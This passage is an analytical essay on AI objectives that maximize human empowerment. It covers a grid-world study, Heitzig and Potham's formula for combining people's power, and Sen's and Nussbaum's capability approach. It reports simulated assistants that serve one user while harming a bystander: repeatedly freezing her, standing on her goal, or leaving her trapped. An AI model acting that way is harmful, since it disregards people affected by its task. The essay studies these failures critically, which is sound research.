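To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a 5 × 5 grid. Each layout contained a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal by the shortest path, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared somewhere else. Only the assistant could move the boxes that blocked their way. The layouts came in four sets of 100, and the assistant had different abilities in each set.

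The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another, which they call goal inference, to help the user reach their current goal. Neither training objective took the bystander into account. The table shows the share of worlds in which the bystander ended up with less power than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
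|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of assistant could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two. Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander. When assistants that maximized empowerment could move any box instead of only nearby ones, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so were less likely to get in the bystander's way.

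With goal inference, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. The researchers hypothesize that it did so because it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The other kind of assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for her movements and had less reason to stop them. If this explanation is right, that assumption protected the bystander, and an assistant that predicted her movements more accurately might find it worthwhile to freeze her.

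The researchers also examined some of the worlds where bystanders lost the most. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, while she kept trying to reach it. Another arranged the boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. In a third world, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

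Under this definition, an assistant can disempower someone by leaving a box alone, because it is compared with a random assistant, which would sooner or later have moved the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this one took nothing from her. Many people would see a moral difference between trapping somebody and failing to free her, but the definition doesn't distinguish between them. The random assistant also makes the last row of the table harder to interpret. It presumably freezes the bystander now and then as well, which makes the 96% more worrying and the 27% less reassuring.

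The percentages also don't show how much power the bystanders lost, because the definition counts any fall, however small. If training had no systematic effect on bystanders, small random differences would still produce a loss in roughly half the worlds. The rates between 43% and 61% are therefore weak evidence that the assistants usually did harm, and the rates of 27% and 31% mean that most bystanders did no worse than they would have with a random assistant. Only the 96% rate is far above what chance would produce.

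Several other features of the experiment limit what it can tell us about real assistants:

- The simulated people never changed their behaviour. A real bystander who kept finding the way blocked might complain, go round or get an assistant of her own.
- The measure looked only three steps ahead, so it would miss a loss that took longer to appear.
- The layouts were not purely random. The program that generated them boxed the user in at the start and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user needed help and the bystander had something to lose.
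- The assistant trained on goal inference did not have to infer anything, because the researchers gave it the user's goal.

The experiment also departs from the definition. Someone who always takes the shortest path is predictable, so her effective empowerment should be close to zero with any assistant. Yang and colleagues avoided this by simulating random moves. They varied a person's first move evenly, had everyone move at random otherwise, and measured how well the first move predicted where the person ended up. The results are therefore a better guide to what the bystander could have done, but they don't measure the influence she had under her actual behaviour.

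### Choices that harm others

The bystander in the grid lost power because an assistant got in her way. People can also use their own power to hurt one another, and counting options gives the ability to injure someone the same weight as any other ability. Suppose a man with eight options gets a gun. Shooting his neighbour becomes a ninth option, and his power rises from 3 bits to 3.17. If he shoots, the injury counts only as a loss of options for the neighbour.

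Many harms leave the victim's options almost unchanged. Suppose a bully twists a classmate's arm every morning before school. By nine o'clock, she can do everything she could have done otherwise. We could add "a morning without pain" to her list of possible goals, but if the list has 1,000 goals and she can attain all the others, losing this one reduces her power by only 0.0014 bits. If twisting her arm is one of 1,000 goals on the bully's list, being able to do it increases his power by the same amount. Since goal-based power is neutral between goals, it doesn't give her loss more weight than his gain.

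Grief registers a little better, but only through its effects. A widow loses the things she could do only with her husband. If she is too distressed to leave the house, a good model of her behaviour will also show that many of her other goals are now out of reach. If she is miserable but carries on with her life, the measure records no further loss. An insult may not change anyone's options. False accusations can have a large effect, but only if other people believe them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* describes how an impersonator could have an assistant broadcast false claims about someone. If none of that person's acquaintances believed the claims, a measure of the person's options would show no harm.

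Mill's harm principle, in *On Liberty*, holds that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Pain can count as such harm, but Mill did not think that every loss to another person justifies interference. Whoever wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, and he held that the losers have no right to be spared it unless the winner used force or fraud. By Yang and colleagues' definition, an assistant that helped one candidate win honestly could have disempowered all the others. A measure of options therefore counts the loss of a fair examination, which Mill's principle excludes, and largely misses the pain of a twisted arm, which his principle includes.

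A measure of empowerment is closer to Mill's view on threats. Mill thought people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A measure that predicted the mob's reaction would also distinguish the two cases, because the mob might leave the dealer unable to do anything.

Heitzig and Potham expect that their system would be even less willing to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. They attribute this to inequality aversion, which makes a gain in power count for more when it goes to someone who has less. They offer no proof, and a simple case suggests that inequality aversion is not enough. Suppose the man has the gun for one step, and any harm to the neighbour also lasts one step. With the formula's weights at 1, a person with I bits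 subtracts 2⁻ᴵ from the system's reward. The table shows how likely the man can be to use the gun before the system would refuse to supply it.

| Neighbour's power beforehand | If the shot costs the neighbour 1 bit | If the shot kills (0 bits afterwards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 bits | 11% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 22% | 1.5% |

In the middle row, the neighbour has as much power as the man had before he got the gun. The figures there would be the same if the man might shoot himself instead, because the formula ignores who holds which power. The system would therefore let him harm an equal as readily as it would let him harm himself. It gives people with little power more protection from injuries that remove 1 bit of power, as Heitzig and Potham intend. But it gives them less protection from being killed, because a person with few options loses less power by dying.

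The system may also favour an attacker who has little power himself. If the man had started with only two options, giving him the gun would increase the system's reward so much that the system would do it even if he were certain to inflict the 1-bit injury on a neighbour with 4 bits. A longer horizon would make the system more careful, since an injury usually outlasts a new option. But it would still weigh the neighbour's injury against the man's extra option, which Mill would not have counted in the man's favour.

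The system also has to estimate the chance that the man shoots. If it has no information about his goals and treats all nine as equally likely, it will put the chance at one in nine. It would then refuse to supply anything whose only new use was to kill his neighbour. It would supply a kitchen knife that could kill the neighbour but also let him cook eight new dishes, because the gain from the dishes would outweigh the predicted danger. Most people who own guns never shoot anybody, and a system can account for this only if it learns what people want.

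### Whose power should count

An AI system that aims at human empowerment needs a list of the people whose power matters. The user is the obvious candidate, because she asked for help. People sometimes need someone on their side, and a lawyer who gave everyone's interests the same weight as her client's would be little use to a client in trouble. The assistant also has the most information about its user. Ellis et al., for example, trained their coding assistant without representing the user's coworkers, who will have to maintain the program. Favoring the user works tolerably well if everyone has an equally capable assistant and all the assistants follow fair rules. But if a manager and her colleague both need the same meeting room and only the manager has an assistant, the colleague never gets the room.

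The case for counting everyone affected is that bystanders suffer some of the harm without having agreed to it. If the user's ability to run her own life matters, theirs presumably does too. But the assistant would then need to know what each bystander is able to do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic when there are many of them. It might also help the user less. When the researchers tried maximizing the sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment, the bystander often gained power but the user reached fewer goals. Counting everyone affected would also mean counting a burglar, who would have more options if the assistant left the back door unlocked.

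Groups might count separately because people can do some things only together, such as going on strike or keeping a language alive. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define the collective power of any group by the goals its members could attain together. But ten people can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and Schmidt asks which groups should matter. One person may belong to a social class, a church, a community of hip-hop fans and the set of everyone with her surname. Schmidt would count collective freedoms only where they are freedoms for individuals too. A skater can perform in a formation only if others join her, but being able to take part is still one of her own freedoms. This avoids having to count every group separately, though it may not satisfy someone who thinks that a people can lose its language even if no individual member loses much.

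Children have little power now but may have a great deal later. Joel Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before she is old enough to make them. An aim based on options perhaps applies most naturally to small children, since nobody can yet know what they will want. But the result depends heavily on how far ahead the system looks. A system that tried to help the least powerful might give a five-year-old the key to the front door if it looked only a short way ahead, but might keep her in school against her parents' wishes if it looked years ahead. In 1972, the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's formal schooling after the eighth grade for religious reasons. A system that counted the children's later options would have had to weigh those options against the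 parents' power to raise their children in their own way.

Future people have a similar claim, because they will live with the irreversible choices that others make today and cannot object to them. If the present generation uses up a river or lets a species die out, everyone who comes later has fewer options. But today's choices also affect how many people there will be. Heitzig and Potham's formula subtracts an amount for each person from the system's reward, so the birth of a child who will have 3 bits of power lowers the reward by 1/8. Unless the child increases other people's power enough to make up for it, the system's reward would be higher if she were not born. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise when the system deals with very large numbers of people, but this problem arises even when a single couple is deciding whether to have their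 first child.

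## Combining many people's power into one objective

Deciding whose power counts leaves open how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose an AI system can either give Anna 64 options and Ben one, or give them eight each. If every option is certain, Anna has 6 bits of power and Ben has none in the first arrangement, while each has 3 bits in the second. The table compares four ways of combining these figures.

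| Rule | 64 and 1 options | 8 and 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the options | 65 | 16 |
| Add up the bits | 6 | 6 |
| Count only the person with the least power | 0 | 3 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, with ξ = 1 | −0.02 | 2 |

Adding up options puts the first arrangement far ahead. Adding up bits produces a tie, because multiplying Anna's options by eight offsets dividing Ben's by eight. Counting only the person with the least power favours the second arrangement but ignores everybody else. If Ben were stuck with one option whatever happened, this rule would give the system no reason to let Anna have 64 options instead of one.

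The rule in the last row is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all the people on the list, I is each person's goal-based power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ at 1 and only sure options, each person's term is simply one divided by the number of options. The sum is 1/64 + 1, or 1.016, in the first arrangement and 1/8 + 1/8, or 0.25, in the second. A lower sum gives a higher P. In effect, the rule adds up people's lack of power, and nearly all of the lack in the first arrangement is Ben's.

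This still allows trade-offs between people. A footnote in the 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham gives how much one person must gain to offset another's loss when ξ = 1 and both have plenty of options. For example, a system could take one of somebody's 20 options if it gave two more to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40. As ξ shrinks towards zero, the ranking approaches the one produced by adding up bits, and as ξ grows, it approaches one that counts only the person with the least power.

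### The axioms behind the rule

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Anonymity requires P to depend only on how many people have each amount of power, so swapping Anna's and Ben's levels of power leaves P the same. Independence requires that whether a change is an improvement does not depend on the power levels of people whose power stays the same. P must also vary smoothly and rise whenever one person gains power and nobody loses any. Together, these axioms imply that P depends on a sum of terms, one for each person, and that each term depends only on that person's power.

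The next axiom limits the shape of the terms by requiring that the ranking of two arrangements stay the same when everyone gains or loses the same number of bits. Everyone would lose the same number if every goal took the same extra time to reach, because the discount would shrink everybody's chances by the same factor. In the example, doubling everyone's options gives 128 and 2 or 16 and 16, and P rises by exactly 1 in both arrangements. Only three kinds of term pass this test: the term can grow exponentially with a person's bits, which includes adding up options; it can grow in proportion to the bits, which amounts to adding them up; or it can level off towards a ceiling, as in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

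To choose the last kind, Heitzig and Potham offer two axioms, either of which is enough:

- Inequality aversion: moving some bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the first person doesn't end up below the second.
- Limited trade-off: when two people are equally powerful, there is some loss to one of them that no gain to the other can make up for.

Adding up options and adding up bits both fail these tests. Neither favours equality, and a large enough gain to Anna can always outweigh Ben's loss.

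Under a further axiom, adding an all-powerful person to the list leaves P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham use it to set the ceiling at zero, but it also excludes the other two kinds of term, because if the terms grew without limit, an all-powerful newcomer would dominate the total. Inequality aversion therefore follows from the other axioms. Anyone who finds the rule too egalitarian would have to reject at least one of those as well as the axiom about inequality, and the most likely candidate is the one about the all-powerful person.

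They might well find it too egalitarian. The axiom sounds like the familiar idea that a pound does more good in a poor person's pocket than in a rich person's, but bits don't pass between people as pounds do. In the first arrangement, taking one bit from Anna and giving Ben one would cut her options from 64 to 32 and raise his from one to two. By this axiom, that is an improvement, even though she loses 32 options and he gains one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, particularly in how strongly they favour equality.

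The logarithm in the formula comes from a final axiom, which concerns only one person. If someone's life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, P for the whole must be the sum of P for the parts. This makes P for a single person ξ times that person's power. The same can't hold for several people without contradicting the axiom about delays.

### Protecting a person's last bit

The ceiling on each person's term protects people who have very little power. Suppose Ben and k other people have two options each, or 1 bit, and the system is considering a change that would leave Ben with a single option and increase everyone else's. Each person's term is 2^(−ξ) before the change, so the sum is

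(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ)

Afterwards, Ben's term alone is 2⁰, or 1. The others' terms are smaller than before but never quite zero, so the new sum is above 1. If k + 1 is no larger than 2^ξ, the old sum was at most 1, and the change has made things worse however much the others gained. So when k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, nothing that happens to the k others can make up for Ben's loss. (People whom the change doesn't affect add the same amount to both sums and drop out.)

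When ξ is 1, k is also 1, and Ben is protected against the interests of one other person. The 2025 version recommends this value and relates it to minimal individual rights, an idea from economics. The right is rather weak, because if the change would raise two other people from two options to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and the system takes away Ben's last choice.

A larger ξ protects him against more people, from 3 at ξ = 2 to 1,023 at ξ = 10 and everyone on Earth at about ξ = 33. At that value, the rule hardly differs from counting only the person with the least power. For example, giving unlimited power to eight billion people who had eight options each could not make up for one person with two options losing a billionth of a bit.

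Even that would not protect Ben from losing his choice to a single person who had none. Suppose he has two options and Anna has one, and the system can take away his choice and give her three options. Before and after the change, one person has a single option, but the other now has three instead of two. By anonymity, which ignores who has which options, the change is therefore an improvement whatever the value of ξ. A right in the ordinary sense belongs to a particular person, so Ben could object that the choice was his.

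### Power over time and under uncertainty

To plan ahead, the system has to combine the values of P at different moments and in different possible futures. Heitzig and Potham use similar axioms to arrive at

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The inner sum runs over the present and all later moments t, and the discount factor γ gives later moments less weight. E is the average over possible futures. The parameters η (eta) and ρ (rho) are positive, and larger values make the system more averse to ups and downs over time and to uncertainty.

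Suppose one policy gives Anna and Ben 1 bit each this year and 2 bits each next year, while another gives one of them 1 bit and the other 2 bits in both years. With ξ and η at 1 and no discount, the policies tie. With η at 2, the second policy is better because it is steadier over time. Now suppose the outcome is uncertain. One policy is sure to give Anna and Ben eight options each, while another has an even chance of giving them either four each or more than a million each. With all the weights at 1, the safe policy is very slightly better, because going from eight options to a million reduces their lack of power by slightly less than going from eight to four increases it.

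The order of these steps also matters. The formula combines people first and then moments, so it doesn't account for whether the same person always has the least power. Suppose the manager and her colleague in the office with one meeting room both want it every day. Whether the manager always gets the room or they take turns, one of them has 1 bit each day and the other has none. P is therefore the same every day, and the formula ranks taking turns no higher than always giving the room to the manager.

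In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, where one first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the results across people. With ξ at 2 and the other weights at 1, this version would favour the rota, though with ξ at 1 it also produces a tie. They prefer their own order for practical reasons, such as getting a figure for the power of everyone alive at a given time. Their order is also the usual one in the economics of growth and climate change, whereas philosophers of welfare more often start from whole lives.

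The office could also toss a coin every morning. Each person would then have 0.32 bits, and P would be −0.68, compared with −0.58 if the manager always got the room. At ξ = 1, the rule ranks the manager's privilege above the coin toss, because with the toss neither person can count on the room. The order reverses when ξ is above about 2.25. It also reverses, narrowly, if the system assumes that each person is as likely to want the room as not, so a small change in the model of people's behaviour can change which scheme looks fairer.

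### Whether a bit means the same for everyone

Economists have long worried about comparing different people's satisfaction, since nobody knows whether Anna's delight at a holiday is greater than Ben's. Heitzig and Potham partly address this problem by calculating power from probabilities. A 50% chance of attaining a goal is a 50% chance for anybody, and because probabilities can't exceed 1, nobody can claim a larger share of resources by caring intensely about everything.

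But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the number of bits also depends on each person's list of goals. Suppose Anna and Ben can each do the same eight things, but the system's records describe Anna's life in more detail and divide each of her goals into eight variants. She now appears to have 64 options, or 6 bits, while Ben appears to have 8 options, or 3 bits. At ξ = 1, a ninth option for Ben reduces the sum by 1/72 and a sixty-fifth for Anna by 1/4,160, so the system gives his next option about 58 times the weight of hers.

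The detailed records would help Anna if the system simply added up people's options, but under a rule that is averse to inequality they count against her because they make her look powerful. So people in closely monitored places might lose out to people on whom the system has little data, and anyone who could get it to use a coarse description of their life would gain.

Giving everyone the same list would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the bits equally important. A choice between two brands of tea is worth 1 bit, and so is a choice between staying with a violent husband and leaving him. The system would protect each just as strongly as a person's last bit. Heitzig and Potham sketch a version that treats each state of the world as one goal, but this only moves the problem to the description of the world, which may still distinguish 50 brands of tea.

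The rule also fails for some lists of goals. If a person can't attain any goal on the list, their power is minus infinity, and their term in the sum is infinite. P is then minus infinity whatever happens to everyone else, so the system can't use it to choose between good and bad arrangements for them. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring that every state of the world count as attaining at least one of each person's possible goals, which keeps everyone's power at 0 bits or above. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop that requirement, which causes no problem in their work because they consider only one person.

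### The aims and conduct of powerful people

Anonymity also means that how people got their power, and what they do with it, makes no difference. A woman who has 64 options because she saved for 30 years has the same 6 bits as a man who has 64 because he embezzled a pension fund. If the system can return the money, it will do so only because the pensioners have less power than he has. If he had stolen it from people richer than himself, the rule would usually favour letting him keep it.

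A person's conduct matters to the extent that the system predicts it will affect other people's power. Suppose a man in prison for violent assault has one option and would have eight if released. Releasing him would lower his term in the sum from 1 to 1/8. If he then injured a neighbour so badly that her options fell from eight to one, her term would rise from 1/8 to 1, which would exactly offset the gain from his release. Counting only these effects, and assuming they last equally long, the system would release him unless it expected at least one such victim. A court would be unlikely to release him if it were nearly certain that he would gravely injure someone.

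The objective could give less weight to the power of people with bad aims or bad records. That would answer the objection about the prisoner, but the system would then have to judge which aims are bad and use that judgment to decide how much each person's freedom should count. If that judgment were mistaken, or the system's owners had chosen it to suit themselves, the system could do a great deal of damage. Anonymity prevents this, but it also rules out unequal weights where they would be reasonable. A narrower exception might let the system take account of court decisions without judging people's aims itself, although it would then depend on the quality of the courts.

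### Births and deaths

The formula's penalty for a couple's first child applies to any added person, though Heitzig and Potham do not make this explicit. Each new person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum, which is positive for every finite I, so P falls however powerful the newcomer is. With ξ at 1, P is 2 for two people with 3 bits each. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers P to 1.42, while adding one with 20 bits instead lowers it by about five millionths of a bit.

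No choice of ξ avoids this, because it follows from two of the axioms. Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, and P always rises when somebody gains power. If a newcomer has less than unlimited power, P must therefore be lower than it would be with an all-powerful newcomer, and so lower than it was before.

If the system stops counting people when they die, a death raises P, and it raises P most when the person had little power. With two people at 3 bits and a third at none, P is −0.32, and it rises to 2 if the third person dies. While she is counted, increasing her power raises P more than increasing anyone else's by the same amount. But her power can rise only a little at a time, while her death immediately removes the full effect of her low power on P.

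Counting the dead at 0 bits prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem with births. The table shows how P changes under three ways of treating people who aren't alive.

| How the system treats people who aren't alive | Someone with 3 bits is born | Someone with 3 bits dies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them off the list | P falls | P rises |
| Counts the dead at 0 bits, but not the unborn | P falls | P falls |
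| Counts both at 0 bits | P rises | P falls |

The second row gives sensible results for deaths but makes births look much worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a life of 80 years at 3 bits adds about 7 to the total that the system tries to keep low. If the person stays on the list at 0 bits forever after death, the life adds about 52. The third row makes every birth an improvement, and it requires a list of everyone who might ever be born. A system that used it would have a strong reason to bring as many of them into existence as possible.

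Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for births of people with more than average power. But the death of the powerless third person would still raise the result, from 1.26 to 3. Another repair adds a credit for each person who is alive. If the credit is half a unit, for example, and ξ = 1, a life with more than two options counts as a gain, and four people with three options each together count for more than one person with unlimited power. In debates about welfare, Derek Parfit called a version of this result the repugnant conclusion. Both repairs also give up the axiom about the all-powerful person, which provided much of the justification for the formula.

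Heitzig and Potham take the set of people as given, although they expect questions about who counts as human to arise in very large contexts. A fixed set is reasonable for a system that books meeting rooms, but not for one that allocates hospital beds or advises people on fertility treatment, because that system's decisions affect who is in the set.

### A trial with equal weights

Yang and colleagues tried one of the simpler rules on their grid worlds, having the assistant maximize the equally weighted sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment. They generated 110 layouts with a key and a goal in varying positions, where a person had to pick up the key before entering the goal.

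The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. In 52% of those layouts, the assistant that maximized the sum raised the bystander's power, and in the other 48% it had no significant effect. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it significantly increased the number of goals the bystander reached and reduced the number the user reached. Yang and colleagues don't report the average size of either change, so it is hard to judge how much the users lost. In one layout they describe in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

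Adding two people's bits together ignores how the bits are divided between them. An assistant that maximized the sum would take a bystander's last bit to give the user slightly more than one, and it would treat 6 bits for one person and none for the other as equal to 3 bits each. This may help explain why the assistant made no significant difference to the bystander in nearly half the layouts, though the researchers don't test that explanation. They consider the choice of weights a difficult question with no correct answer to check against.

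There is less evidence about the inequality-averse rule. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot on their objective in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, even though it didn't know which cell she wanted to reach. This supports the measure of individual power. But she was the only person in the grid, so the experiment didn't test how the objective combines people's power.

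An assistant could also use the combined figure as a limit instead of maximizing it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system might serve its own user as usual, as long as it didn't reduce everyone's combined power in the long run. A user would then lose less than under an equally weighted sum. How much protection bystanders got would depend on the formula. In the office where both people always want the room, switching from a coin toss to reservations for the manager raises P from −0.68 to −0.58 at ξ = 1, so the limit would still let her assistant reserve the room at midnight.

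### Shared power and an outcome that everyone dislikes

Suppose that all these problems had solutions and people shared power fairly. They could still use it in a way that left everybody worse off by their own lights. Amartya Sen gave the classic demonstration in 1970, in a theorem now called the liberal paradox. It concerns methods of ranking outcomes for a society, and it shows that no method can meet three conditions without sometimes going round in circles:

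- The method works whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks that outcome higher.
- At least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference settles the ranking.

Sen's example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a prude and a man with more liberal tastes, whom Sen called Lewd. The prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy the thought of the prude reading it even more. If each man's preference decides whether he or nobody reads the book, then nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer that the prude read it rather than Lewd, so the prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, which makes the ranking circular.

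If each man has his own copy, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself whatever the other does, and both end up with an outcome they like less than another possible one. The table shows how they rank the four outcomes.

| Outcome | The prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads it | 1st | 4th |
| Only the prude reads it | 2nd | 2nd |
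| Only Lewd reads it | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both read it | 4th | 1st |

Regardless of what the other does, the prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read. So only Lewd reads. Both men rank this outcome third, although their shared second choice is that only the prude reads.

If each man's only possible goals are to read his own copy or not to read it, each has 1 bit of power, and P is 0 at ξ = 1. An AI system could get them the outcome they both prefer by making Prude read his copy and hiding Lewd's, but that would leave both with 0 bits and lower P to −1, so a system that maximized P would leave them alone. Heitzig and Potham's rule avoids Sen's contradiction by giving up his second condition. P rises if somebody gains power and nobody loses any, which is a similar condition for power, but the rule gives no weight to what everyone prefers.

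Many people would say that the system is right to leave the two readers alone, because what each man reads is none of the other's business. That reply is less convincing when the stakes are more ordinary. Suppose two households in a narrow valley can heat with wood or electricity. Wood is cheaper, and each household would rather burn it whatever the other does, but both would prefer clean air to two smoking chimneys. The system would have a reason to act if the smoke made them too ill to work, because their power would fall. But if the smoke only makes the valley unpleasant to live in, they have as many options as before, and the system has no reason to act.

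The households could sign a contract to use electricity. A contract that both could enforce would let each household secure clean air with the other's agreement, so a system that increased people's power might well offer to draw up contracts in general. But it would have little reason to suggest this one because, unlike an assistant that had asked the households what they want, it doesn't know that both want clean air.

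Contracts work less well for the readers. The prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would welcome the deal. But each would have a reason to break his promise in private, so an assistant enforcing the contract would have to watch the prude read and search Lewd's house for another copy.

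## How the capability approach differs from maximizing empowerment

Amartya Sen introduced the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed it into a theory of justice. Like measures of empowerment, it looks at what people could do as well as what they actually do. But it also requires somebody to judge which of those things are worth being able to do, and researchers turned to empowerment largely to avoid such judgements. For example, smoke in the valley reduces nobody's power until it makes people too ill to do things. The capability approach can count the smoke as a harm sooner, because breathing clean air is itself part of living well.

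### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, reading novels or going on strike. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve functionings that they have reason to value. Sen explained the difference with two people who go without food. One is fasting and could eat whenever she liked, while the other has nothing to eat. They are equally undernourished, but only the one fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

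Counting options also distinguishes the two women. If we consider only whether they eat, the fasting woman has 1 bit of empowerment and the starving woman has none. Goal-based power gives the same figures, as long as the model of the fasting woman's behaviour predicts that she would eat if she wanted to. Effective empowerment is zero for both women, because someone who never eats is perfectly predictable. An assistant that relied on this measure would therefore count no loss to the fasting woman if it emptied her kitchen.

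The same resources can give people very different capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn resources into a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that a bicycle doesn't help someone without legs get about, even if she is delighted to own one. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, add that a bicycle is much more useful in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in a desert. Social norms matter too, so a law that keeps girls in school until they are eighteen may achieve little in a neighbourhood that disapproves of educating them.

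Measures of empowerment handle most conversion factors well because they are based on outcomes rather than possessions, so a bicycle that nobody can ride adds nothing. The 2005 measure does not handle skill well, however. A woman who can't read a timetable can still board any train in the station, so her empowerment is the same as that of someone who can read it. Her goal-based power is lower, because she will often board the wrong train.

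Conversion factors also affect how resources should be shared. Suppose an AI system has £24 to divide between Anna and Ben. Each pound gives Anna one option, but Ben has a disability and needs two pounds for each option. A rule that added up their options would give Anna all the money, which is the kind of result Sen objected to in utilitarianism. The rule Heitzig and Potham propose, with ξ set to 1, gives Anna £10 and Ben £14, so she has ten options and he has seven.

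However, Sen doesn't think capabilities should always be equalized. Women tend to live longer than men for largely biological reasons, so a health service could make lifespans more equal by favouring men. He thinks this would be unfair to women. A rule based only on how much power people end up with leaves out that kind of unfairness.

### Well-being and agency

In lectures published in 1985, Sen distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of whatever she has reason to value, including things that do her no good. He considered each as both an achievement and a freedom.

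| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How well her own life goes | How good a life she could have |
| Agency | How far she succeeds in the aims she values | How far she could succeed in them |

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Amartya Sen described a doctor who would gladly give up her comforts to work in a very poor country but can't afford to go. When her income rises, she gains well-being freedom, because she could live better at home, and agency freedom, because she could now go abroad. If she goes, she achieves more of what she values but may be worse off. More freedom can therefore lower a person's welfare even when she makes no mistake and nobody pressures her.

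Empowerment belongs in the right-hand column. It is closer to agency freedom than to well-being freedom because it isn't restricted to what would be good for the person. But agency freedom concerns the doctor's own aims. If she only wants to treat patients abroad, a hundred new ways to decorate her clinic would raise her empowerment considerably but not her agency freedom. Goal-based power has the same problem unless its list of goals resembles hers. Effective empowerment fits in neither column, since it depends on what she actually does but doesn't measure whether she succeeds.

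Sen also thinks that people can gain freedom without gaining a choice, and his example is the eradication of malaria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this enhances people's capability without adding to their options, since nobody can now choose to live in a malarial area. The formal measures capture the gain when malaria stops people from carrying out their plans. Suppose a woman could do any of eight things this season, but there is a 20% chance that malaria will keep her in bed whatever she plans. She has 2.4 bits of empowerment and 2.36 bits of goal-based power, and both rise to 3 bits once the disease is gone. However, if malaria made her feverish all season but she still did whatever she had planned, eradicating it would leave both measures at 3 bits.

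### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen never drew up a complete list of valuable capabilities. Nussbaum did, and argued that governments owe every citizen at least a minimum level of each:

- Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
- Bodily health: good health, adequate food and shelter.
- Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in matters of sex and reproduction.
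- Senses, imagination and thought: using them in an educated way, with freedom of expression and religion.
- Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel gratitude or justified anger.
- Practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own.
- Affiliation: living with and for others, who treat one as an equal.
- Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
- Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
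- Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, owning property and working on fair terms.

In Nussbaum's view, a surplus of one capability can't make up for falling below the threshold in another. A government that gives people excellent theatres but no safety from assault has still failed them. If it can't bring everyone up to every threshold, it faces what she calls a tragic choice, in which it wrongs someone whatever it does. It should then look for a way to avoid that choice in future. Her example is poor families who need their children's wages. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and free lunches, which eased these families' choice between food and education.

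Maximizing empowerment allows a loss in one capability to be offset by a gain in another, which Nussbaum forbids. When two areas of life are independent, the bits in each add up, so three bits of movement and three of play count the same as no movement and six bits of play. The inequality aversion in Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't prevent this, because it only penalizes inequality between people, not between areas of one person's life.

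Within a single life, their preference for reliability conflicts with keeping people above minimum thresholds. Suppose a man can see a doctor when he wants to 60% of the time and can watch the film he wants 80% of the time. If those are his only goals and the exponent is 2, his power is log₂(0.36 + 0.64), or 0 bits. If his access to a doctor falls to 40% and his access to the film rises to 100%, his power rises to log₂(0.16 + 1), or 0.21 bits. The system would make this change even if it left him below any reasonable minimum for health.

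### Five points of difference

The table compares the approaches on questions that an AI designer would have to settle.

| Question | Maximizing empowerment | Sen | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which options count? | Every distinct outcome, or every goal on a list | Those people have reason to value | Those that serve the ten capabilities |
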